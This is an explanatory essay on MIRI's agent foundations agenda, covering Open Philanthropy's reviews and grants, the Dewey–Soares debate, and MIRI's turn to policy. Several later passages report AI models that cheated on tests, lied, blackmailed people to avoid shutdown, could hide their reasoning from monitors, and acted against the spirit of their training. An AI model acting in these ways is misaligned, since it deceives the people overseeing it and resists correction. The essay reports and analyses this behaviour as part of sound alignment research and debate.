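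"Asymptotic Convergence" had the worst reviews. The first outside reviewer wrote that several problems in the main proof made it impossible to establish whether the result was valid, but suspected that considerable effort could fix them. For example, the proof follows a series of predictions and requires each new outcome to be unpredictable from what came before. The reviewer thought some of its definitions depended on the series' eventual length, which could reveal something about later outcomes.

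Another problem was that the proof applied a probability bound that holds for a fixed number to a random one, which is not valid in general. For example, a die has a one in six chance of landing on at least 6, but it is certain to land on at least the number it lands on. The reviewer suggested a fix for this step.

Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor posted clarifications confirming that the definitions used only earlier observations, and MIRI added the clarifications to the paper. Soares's reply did not mention the step with the random number. The written proof was incomplete, but the reviewer never argued that the theorem was false.

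The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares answered that the paper's example of the coin-tossing gambler was meant to show how such methods fail. He also thought the result was less trivial than the reviewer recognised. But he agreed with nearly everything in the second outside review, which said the paper added very little to what people already knew.

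The two outsiders disagreed on matters of fact. The first named nine earlier papers and theses on delayed feedback and said at least two of the papers already allowed unbounded delays. The second knew of no other paper that did. The first thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks but might need a month or two to write a correct proof. The second thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. Since the first had found gaps in the proof, the second's estimate was probably too low.

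Open Philanthropy said only that Kosoy's draft received "very mixed reviews", and it did not publish them.

### The overall verdict

Open Philanthropy reported that, apart from the HOL paper, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI, compared with other research it might fund. It was much less sure of the second conclusion. Some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could be valuable if researchers pursued them well. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. (Dewey published his own doubts about the agenda in 2017.)

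According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers thought the amount of work in the submissions was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a student with a supervisor would have achieved substantially more.

This comparison is harsh, but it is also loose. It summarises a conversation and covers five selected pieces of work, not everything MIRI did in 18 months. Only one of the four advisers had reviewed logical induction. One donor who supported MIRI that year thought the comparison unfair because it gave too little credit for stating the problems precisely, after which solving them may be easy. But the reviewers considered more than how hard the theorems were. The first outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence", for example, mainly objected to its definitions.

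### How good were Soares's predictions?

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict their results. Soares estimated the chances of a "bad", "meh" or "good" response but warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers. The reviewers did not use these grades, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of what they wrote.

| Paper | Judgement | Bad | Meh | Good | Outcome |
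|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL | Outsiders, on quality | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good |
| HOL | Advisers, on progress by MIRI's standards | 25% | 25% | 50% | Good |
| HOL | Advisers, on value for AI safety | 55% | 30% | 15% | One meh, one bad |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Outsiders, on quality | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two meh |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Advisers, on progress by MIRI's standards | 15% | 40% | 45% | Bad or meh |
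| "Inductive Coherence" | Advisers, on value for AI safety | 45% | 35% | 20% | Bad or meh |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | Outsiders, on quality | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two bad |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Outsiders, on quality | 40% | 35% | 25% | Mixed |

Soares correctly predicted the general response and some of the details. As he expected, outsiders accepted the mathematics of "Inductive Coherence" but wondered what it was for, and they complained that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored standard simplifications.

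He expected most reviewers not to understand the HOL paper and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorems, but its only outside reviewer understood it very well. This is only weak evidence against his forecasts as a whole, because if each of the four papers had gone to one independent outsider, his numbers would have implied a chance of 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.75, or about 50%, that at least one would receive a good review.

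His other, more serious mistake was writing that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. The first outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought they had found several.

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and considered most of the criticisms reasonable. It was still more confident than the reviewers that the two papers on logical uncertainty had been steps in the right direction, because those papers had led directly to logical induction. MIRI thought that if the reviewers could not see this, either it had explained itself badly or the papers alone were not enough to judge by.

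### What the review could measure

MIRI had warned that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was true, an unimpressed review is only weak evidence of poor work. As an invented example, suppose reviewers are unimpressed by 80% of good research of this kind and 95% of poor research. After one unimpressed review, someone who started with a 50% probability that the research was good should lower it only to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%.

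This argument defends MIRI against a general lack of enthusiasm, but not against specific complaints. A specialist can notice a gap in a proof, a missing reference or confusing notation without sharing MIRI's view of AI. The review was therefore most informative about the papers' technical quality. It was also fairly good evidence that MIRI had not explained its reasons clearly, since Dewey remained unconvinced after 100 hours.

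The review was much weaker evidence of whether MIRI was studying the right problems. Only the advisers had to judge this, and they had their own research direction, which they had set out in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". One adviser listed papers by Christiano and Steinhardt among the approaches that did more than "Asymptotic Convergence" to deal with limited computing power, and admitted that the list was "very biased". Few people had thought carefully about AI safety, so Open Philanthropy could not easily have found equally informed judges with no stake in the question.

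The sample was also small, with one or two outside reviewers for each paper, and Open Philanthropy described no comparison group. If the same people had reviewed a few papers from another safety team, without knowing who wrote them, it would be clearer whether MIRI's work was unusually weak or typical of early work on such problems.

### Why $500,000?

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it doubted the value of the research. It thought one could make a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and it chose $500,000 to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI without endorsing it fully. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates the award to August 2016.

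Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the five submissions. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention to it. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations, including CFAR, get started. MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved some payment for that.

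Other reasons concerned the research. Open Philanthropy admitted that its assessment might be wrong, and MIRI's approach was so unusual that few other funders were likely to support it. MIRI was also more pessimistic than most about making AI safe, and Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from having some people concentrate on how standard methods could fail.

Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. It was concerned that, apart from Taylor, MIRI's staff had very little practical experience with machine learning.

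In a list Open Philanthropy published that December, Dewey and Beckstead both suggested MIRI to individual donors. Dewey thought no other organisation concentrated so fully on catastrophic risks from AI. He admired MIRI's focus on whatever it believed would be most effective, though he disagreed with it about what that was. He called the size of the grant "fairly arbitrary" and told donors not to treat it as decisive evidence. Beckstead preferred MIRI to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute mainly because he thought MIRI had a larger funding gap.

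### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant at the same level after a year and to reassess MIRI in more depth after two. Instead, in October 2017, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which was 2.5 times as much per year as the earlier grant.

Open Philanthropy explained that it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety. The field in general and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered the researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

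Its advisers' views, on balance, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. But it had become more confident in a more limited claim, that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can expect the work to fail and still think it worth funding, if success would be important enough. For example, a project with a 5% chance of producing $100 million in benefits will probably fail, but its expected benefit is $5 million.

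According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant was set at $1.25 million a year because that was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would stay independent and not collapse if one funder left.

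### How much should one review count?

A philosopher of science criticised the decision in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. The critic pointed out that the new grant was more than twice as large as a typical starting grant from the European Research Council, one of Europe's most prestigious awards for researchers, but came with a far shorter explanation than MIRI's first grant had. When asked for its criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning and did not have permission to share it or name the expert. The critic thought a panel of experts should have assessed the project's methods and MIRI's publication record, preferably after an open call for proposals.

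The complaint about secrecy is strong. Outsiders can't tell whether the expert praised the mathematics of logical induction, its relevance to safety, or both. They also can't tell how many people Open Philanthropy consulted before it found an enthusiast. If each outstanding researcher had an independent 10% chance of loving the work, a funder who asked ten of them would find at least one who loved it about 65% of the time.

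The argument for a panel is weaker. Panels suit established fields, where experts agree on what good work looks like, but a funder looking for rare, large successes may still do well to back a project that one expert loves and four doubt. Logical induction also provided evidence that MIRI had improved, apart from the expert's opinion. It was a much stronger result than the two papers it grew out of, and anyone with the training could check its proofs.

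The review was therefore significant evidence that MIRI could produce excellent technical work, which Open Philanthropy had doubted in 2016, but much weaker evidence that the agenda would help make AI safe. Several of Open Philanthropy's advisers had studied the arguments on that question, and one admiring reviewer did not outweigh them.

### The later grants

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI two more large grants, using a new method to set the amounts. A committee of staff and outside advisers voted on how to divide a budget among several organisations, and each grant was the average of their votes.

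| Awarded | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years |

The 2019 figure includes money added that November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety, which brings the total to about $14.8 million. MIRI expected the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021, more than the 50% Open Philanthropy had aimed for in 2017. MIRI also received $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

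The later grants provide little information about the mathematics of 2014–2017. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it saw the same basic advantages and disadvantages as before, and it published no new technical review with either grant. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019), it admitted that it was not vetting these organisations as thoroughly as it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes seemed to overestimate the depth of its investigations.

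## Would the mathematics apply to the AI systems that were coming?

Open Philanthropy's reviewers had mostly judged individual papers. In July 2017, three months before the larger grant, Dewey asked whether highly reliable agent design (HRAD) was likely to help at all. His essay, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, is the fullest argument on the question by anyone outside MIRI. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Soares and others replied. Colleagues and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of a draft, and Dewey thought some of it was very likely wrong, though he did not know which parts.

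### Dewey's version of MIRI's case

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp argument, so he put one together himself:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
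4. Designers therefore need to start from such an account.

This argument treats HRAD as basic science and does not depend on any particular failure. It compares HRAD to Maxwell's work on electromagnetism and Turing's on computation, which proved useful in ways few people could have predicted. Dewey agreed with much of it. He found AIXI and causal decision theory unsatisfying for most of the reasons MIRI gave. He also thought people should be very worried about any advanced AI if nobody could explain why it would be aligned, but he doubted that HRAD would provide that explanation.

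### From 25% to 10%

Dewey took HRAD to be a search for complete axiomatic descriptions, sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of good reasoning. He knew of no case where one had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but MIRI hoped for much more than inspiration.

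In theory, a neural network that predicts a sequence could be described as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction. Dewey doubted that this description would help anyone understand how the network works or fails. An approximation might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. For example, logical induction's guarantees depend on eventually considering every efficient trader, so a version that only ever considered a thousand would not have the same guarantees.

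He put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. Much of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017.

Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers championed the work. Poor communication did not seem to explain this, because the 2016 reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and researchers had taken up other MIRI topics such as corrigibility. He acknowledged that valuable work can have few advocates. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it closely thought so, yet it had few advocates in the profession. But he knew of no similar group of AI specialists who admired the rest of HRAD. Given both doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help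 people build aligned AI, assuming that researchers did little other work on alignment.

They were doing other work, and Dewey thought some of it looked better. Drawing on Christiano's ideas, he described training a system to reason in steps that match human examples or that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to follow from a series of steps that people had endorsed. A system looking for savings in a hospital might notice that fewer patients would mean lower costs, but people would reject the next step of turning patients away. The system could also ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Christiano argued that it would not need to understand people perfectly, because even a vague understanding is enough to know that they do not want to be killed and would like to be consulted.

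Dewey was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising than HRAD. He thought HRAD would have little to add if this research succeeded, so he lowered his estimate of HRAD's usefulness to about 10%. (The 10% can't be calculated from the 75%, which is not the probability that the alternative would work.) He also expected that if a lack of basic theory did cause trouble, some of it would appear in earlier and weaker systems, while researchers could still respond. He made an exception for a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

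Dewey still wanted somebody to fund HRAD. He thought that a 10% chance of significant help was worth something, that few other funders would pay for it, and that it would be a mistake to give MIRI's more optimistic view a probability as low as 1%. He considered MIRI's existing size about right. One reader disagreed, writing that if a topic has a 10% chance of being decisive for humanity's survival, everyone available should work on it.

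### Soares's answers

Soares called Dewey's reconstruction "a decent summary" but rewrote its third step. He expected any large program to contain plenty of trivial flaws but did not think they would cause a catastrophe. He worried about choices that seem small early in the design but make the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that misses the marker continues into memory it should not touch, and this was still a major source of security holes decades later.

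He expected a careful team either to fail to build advanced AI at all or to see clearly that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it. He thought the team was less likely to destroy the world. Like Dewey, he expected visible warnings, but Dewey was more hopeful that researchers could act on them.

Soares thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that the field already used, such as searching through possible plans. He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes, who is known for a rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Designers can use Bayesian theory to see where a method will fail, even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner. For example, the rule multiplies a hypothesis's starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a system that starts a hypothesis at zero can never learn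 it. MIRI had used this example in 2015. Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

The comparison is a fair answer to Dewey's demand for a complete description of a real system, since a theory can help without such a description. But people can apply Bayes's rule to a small problem by hand, whereas MIRI's algorithm for logical induction was too slow for practical use.

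Kaj Sotala suggested a more modest role for HRAD, similar to that of temporal logic in programming. When several processes in a program share data, they can easily overwrite one another's work or wait for one another forever. Programmers use temporal logic, a formal language, to state exactly what should happen, such as that every process that requests a resource eventually gets it. This helps them design and check the part of the program that is easiest to get wrong, even though the logic does not describe the whole program.

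Dewey had understood MIRI's case to rest on unforeseen problems. Soares gave those less weight and named several kinds of failure that people could foresee:

- The system looks for extreme solutions that nobody had in mind.
- Its goal matches the intended one while it is weak but not once it is strong.
- It can do better by misleading its programmers.

Soares did not match each research problem to one of these failures. He thought that better understanding one problem, such as how an AI should reason about actions it does not take, would help a little with all of them. Dewey found this confusing, because Soares seemed to choose problems by thinking about failures while denying any simple link between the two. Soares's position is consistent but hard to test, because no single failure in a real system would show that a particular piece of HRAD had been needed.

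### What they really disagreed about

Dewey was not sure that he and MIRI disagreed much about whether HRAD would apply to the first advanced systems. They disagreed more about how hard it would be to align such systems without a principled understanding of them, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Soares and Open Philanthropy's advisers also disagreed on these two questions.

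Wei Dai, whose earlier proposals had shaped MIRI's decision theory, argued in the comments that HRAD might draw mainstream research away from opaque designs. A system that reasoned only in ways people approved of would have to compete with rivals that used any technique that worked, however dangerous. Another commenter thought both approaches were very unlikely to solve this problem. Soares had told this commenter he hoped for an insight like Pearl's models of cause and effect, but the commenter had seen no good argument that theory would produce AI that was "just plain better".

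The case for HRAD was also stronger if AI was likely to become superhuman in one sudden jump, because designers would then have to get the fundamentals right the first time. If AI improved gradually, they could test each system and try several methods.

Wei Dai also suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Steinhardt answered that Christiano had also written far less in its defence. Steinhardt had followed MIRI since 2011 without being convinced by its arguments for particular research directions, and he had thought of nearly all his objections himself. But he admitted that an approach so close to ordinary machine learning might fail for reasons that everyone in the field would overlook.

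Christiano replied that his ideas were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and he was already writing code. He added that Solomonoff induction and logical induction have reliability problems much like those of machine learning, so MIRI would have to solve those problems eventually. He thought this was a reason to work on the shared problems before decision theory or self-reference.

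### Four arguments for HRAD

In 2020, Issa Rice wrote in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* that it was "not even clear what the disagreement is about". Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022) separated four arguments that people had been mixing together.

| Argument | What HRAD would provide | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful understanding, with no claim that HRAD matters most | It might speed up AI in general more than alignment |
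| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, without which alignment is hopeless | Other research clarifies concepts too, and a rough theory may be too weak to rely on |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned AI from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to use |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | The same, though the aim is far more ambitious |

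MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, although critics, apparently including Dewey, had attributed that aim to MIRI. So Dewey and Soares were partly arguing about different things. If HRAD cannot describe a neural network, that counts heavily against the last two arguments but much less against deconfusion.

On this map, the case for HRAD also requires that safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. That condition is too strict, because someone who is merely unsure whether such research will succeed can still support HRAD as insurance, as Dewey did. Later events have provided more evidence about this condition than about the others.

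### The AI that arrived

Advanced AI did come from deep learning, and MIRI's research did not change that. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, described modern AI as "grown more than designed", the result of repeating a simple optimisation step many times on an enormous amount of computing power. By Dewey's reasoning, this makes HRAD less likely to apply, since much of his 25% estimate depended on advanced AI looking different from deep learning.

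Dewey was also right that learning from people would be useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Pachocki called this method key to training the early AI assistants. By 2026, other AI systems did most of the grading, usually by checking a model's behaviour against written principles.

But Dewey had wanted people to approve the reasoning itself, and OpenAI deliberately avoids training its models that way. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company rewards only the results. Grading the reasoning might teach a model to write acceptable thoughts and hide the rest, and researchers could then no longer learn about its aims by reading them. So these models are trained without the safeguard that Dewey found most reassuring, human approval of each step. Researchers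 can still look for a harmful plan in the written reasoning, but Pachocki reported that this monitoring was becoming less reliable as models improved.

### How well has it worked?

In January 2026, Jan Leike, who had worked with MIRI's researchers on the grain of truth problem and was by then at Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved*. He described a test in which one AI tries to make another misbehave by putting it in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and a third AI judges the result. Models from early 2025 had cheated on programming tests and lied, and most were "happy to blackmail humans to prevent their discontinuation". During the year, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improved considerably. Anthropic added some training examples and scenarios aimed at behaviour like blackmail, and from September its new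 models almost never behaved that way in tests.

This evidence supports both sides of the old dispute. Models did resist shutdown and deceive people, as MIRI's arguments about agents had predicted. Yet fairly simple training largely stopped them, at least in tests, although nobody had solved the shutdown problem mathematically. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) records that his view of how hard alignment is would change depending on whether AI systems turned deceptive despite modest efforts to prevent it, and on how well simple oversight worked. The deception should therefore have made him more worried, and the success of simple training less worried.

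Leike was judging his own company's models with a measure he called very imperfect, but others described a similar pattern. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". Boaz Barak found in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement had not kept up with the rising stakes.

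Pachocki gave an example of training's remaining gaps from an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. He thought that the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

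Dewey's forecast has therefore been more accurate than MIRI's about which methods would be useful and whether weaker systems would give informative warnings. Soares was right about several kinds of failure, and about companies building very capable systems they did not understand. The evidence does not yet settle whether people can align a system far more intelligent than themselves without better theory. Leike called the work up to January 2026 "easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted that people might have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he expected them to learn a great deal from experiments before then. He also thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility was weak evidence that none existed, because so few people had tried.

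### The missing theory

Soares's complaint that nobody understood why neural networks worked is still largely true. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models apply what they have learned to new situations. The British government's AI Security Institute has asked researchers for a concise theory that predicts how training shapes a network. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, hopes to use mathematics to detect structure in a model as training adds it. These projects support Soares's belief that designers need theory, but they study trained networks, whereas HRAD started from an ideal agent.

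Kosoy called the two camps "Prosers" and "Poets" in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. Prosers, who include most safety researchers in industry, try to align the kind of AI that companies already build, while Poets, who include many people at MIRI, want a theory first.

Leike's plan for superintelligence would give AI the kind of problem that MIRI thought people had to solve themselves. He wants to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as people and more trustworthy, and let it work out how to align its successors. He argued that people could check its research because the work would be in their own field. A reader objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

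## Why did MIRI move away from the agenda, and who continued it?

MIRI moved away from the 2014 agenda in stages. In 2017 it began a new, mostly private line of research, which soon took up more of its effort than agent foundations. By the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in that research too. In 2023 they turned to policy and public communication, and in mid-2024 the remaining agent foundations team left MIRI.

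### Less time than expected

In April 2017 MIRI reported that its senior staff expected general AI somewhat sooner than they had a year or two before, though they still thought it might well not arrive by 2035. MIRI cited the money and talent entering the field, and the leading laboratories that openly aimed at general AI. It was also struck by AlphaGo, which within months had gone from losing to the weakest human professionals to dominating the best, without any major new idea.

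If general AI was close, slow research was less likely to pay off, and the first general AI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning. MIRI nevertheless spent less time on its machine-learning agenda and began a different kind of work, which was "very preliminary and exploratory". It planned to keep this work private until at least late 2017, in case the results helped people build more capable AI.

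Soares expected the public research to make less progress in 2017 than in 2016. On MIRI's five-point scale, he scored progress on logical uncertainty and naturalised induction at 5 for 2016 and predicted 2 for 2017. For Vingean reflection he scored 4 and predicted 1, and he expected decision theory to stay at 3. The predictions took account of how many hours researchers would spend on each subject, so they suggest that effort was already moving elsewhere.

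MIRI did not publish how it divided its time between agent foundations and the new research, and its descriptions changed in emphasis. In 2018 it called the agent foundations problems "a major focus" that it was studying in parallel with the new research. In 2020 it called the new research its largest focus of the past few years.

In December 2017, MIRI (2017) wrote that the most likely path to a good outcome was for one careful project to build a limited AI system, just capable enough to do the few scientific and engineering tasks needed to end the immediate danger. The developers would have to know which problem each part of the system was solving. MIRI expected most ways of building general AI to make this impossible without years of extra work, so it hoped research could find a more understandable approach early.

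### Research in private

*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the new research only in general terms. The research came from ideas that Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had developed separately, and Fallenstein had started a forerunner about three years earlier. One aim was to replace gradient descent, the method deep learning uses to adjust a network's numbers. MIRI wanted a method that was just as widely applicable but that people could understand and align from the start. It also tested some alignment problems in software.

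Soares thought both programmes served the same purpose, "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he could not see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. He valued logical induction for a similar reason. It was a theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical facts, and a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory.

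The new work was also easier to staff. Agent foundations required a rare kind of mathematician, whereas MIRI now believed that good engineers could help it make progress.

By then MIRI had decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that a theory of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought a discovery like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, would be safe to publish because it keeps track of errors but does not make computers faster. A discovery like probability theory might not be, because although the theory alone is not enough to recognise a cat in a photograph, it helped people invent the programs that can. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.

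He also reported that researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and that they thought more freely in meetings that would stay private. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time and seemed to help few outsiders.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money, get criticism and help researchers elsewhere. MIRI could now accept these drawbacks because it had more money. But under the policy, few outsiders could check the work as Open Philanthropy's reviewers had in 2016, when they found gaps in a proof.

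### "Largely failed"

In 2018, Soares wrote that none of the researchers expected the new work "to die soon". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he reported that it had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong, but he thought progress had been too slow given how soon general AI might arrive. MIRI remained just as pessimistic about most other groups' proposals.

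This verdict was about the research that began in 2017, not the 2014 agenda. The later research was an expensive failure. MIRI spent over $7.4 million in 2020, more than four times what it spent in 2016. Most of the work was private, so other researchers can learn little from it.

MIRI judged agent foundations more favourably, though not always. In 2018 Soares counted logical induction, reflective oracles and functional decision theory among its successes, along with early statements of problems such as corrigibility. In early 2024 MIRI wrote that the whole field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". Commenting on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee gave a personal view that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", while the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. These views are compatible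 if the team did good work that was still far from providing a method for aligning real systems.

### From research to policy

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for better plans while keeping its agent foundations team at the same size. MIRI (2023) then announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained the change in early 2024.

Bourgon gave two main reasons in his update. The first was that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because some of its staff were more impressed by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they had expected to be. In late 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that general AI was nine years away. The second reason was that MIRI had found the public and policymakers more receptive than expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt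 to large new training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build the legal and technical means of stopping it later.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term, and suggested using its experience with agent foundations to develop theory that could support regulation.

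The new strategy reversed a choice MIRI made in 2013, when it cut back outreach because others could do it with more prestige. As late as 2018, Soares wrote that MIRI was "simply and only" trying to make progress on alignment itself.

The agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant and Demski, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered making the team a separately funded group under its own legal umbrella, but decided against it.

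In the comments on MIRI's (2024) newsletter, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI would not support the research people would need to do during the pause. Someone at MIRI replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, but was glad that the research existed. A shortage of money was probably not the reason, since MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves that December. MIRI said the mathematics would take too long, and did not claim that anyone had shown it to be mistaken.

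In 2026 MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence, and Soares is its president. He and Yudkowsky set out their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026), the book argues that if companies built a superintelligence the way they build AI now, it would acquire goals nobody meant to give it, and humanity would almost certainly not survive. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this.

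### "Embedded Agency"

MIRI's researchers had restated the agenda before the team left. In late 2018 Garrabrant and Demski published the first version of "Embedded Agency", a series of posts that MIRI presented as an introduction to its research. They derived the agenda's problems from the single fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts in. Such an agent has no sharp boundary, is smaller than its surroundings, has to reason about itself, and is made of parts that may work against one another.

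| 2014 agenda | "Embedded Agency" |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models, logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models |
| Decision theory | Decision theory |
| Vingean reflection, value learning, corrigibility | Robust delegation |
| No separate problem | Subsystem alignment |

The new version kept all six problems but no longer divided them into designing reliable agents, correcting mistakes and specifying goals. Garrabrant and Demski treated the case where people build an AI and the case where an AI builds a successor together, because in both the builders have to trust an agent that may be smarter than they are.

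Subsystem alignment concerns systems that produce a part with goals of its own. Soares compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use their intelligence to get ice cream and video games. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, worked with Garrabrant and others on how training could similarly produce a machine-learning system with goals different from the one it was trained for. Their work brought one part of the programme much closer to the AI that companies were building.

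Garrabrant later developed Cartesian frames, which MIRI described in 2020 as a new way of thinking about agency. The usual model starts with an agent and an environment that exchange fixed kinds of inputs and outputs. With Cartesian frames, the boundary between agent and environment depends on how someone chooses to divide up a situation. For example, a robot's camera can count as part of the robot or as part of its surroundings.

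### Kosoy's learning theory

Kosoy worked on many of the same problems using learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can achieve with limited data or computing power. She and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework for a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the true description of the world, which is a difficulty AIXI has whenever it meets another AIXI.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed. Suppose an agent knows that every second digit in a stream is 0 but knows nothing about the rest. It can choose the action with the best worst-case result, given what it knows, without inventing probabilities for the other digits.

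In its 2020 update, MIRI thought the framework might apply to decision theory, self-reference, agents that are part of their own world, and combining probability with logic. Kosoy therefore kept much of highly reliable agent design, including its aim of a general theory of agents, but she relied much less than the early agenda had on agents that search for formal proofs.

### New homes for the research

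Some researchers had left MIRI long before 2024. Critch was at UC Berkeley by late 2017, and Hubinger moved to Anthropic and studied the alignment of language models.

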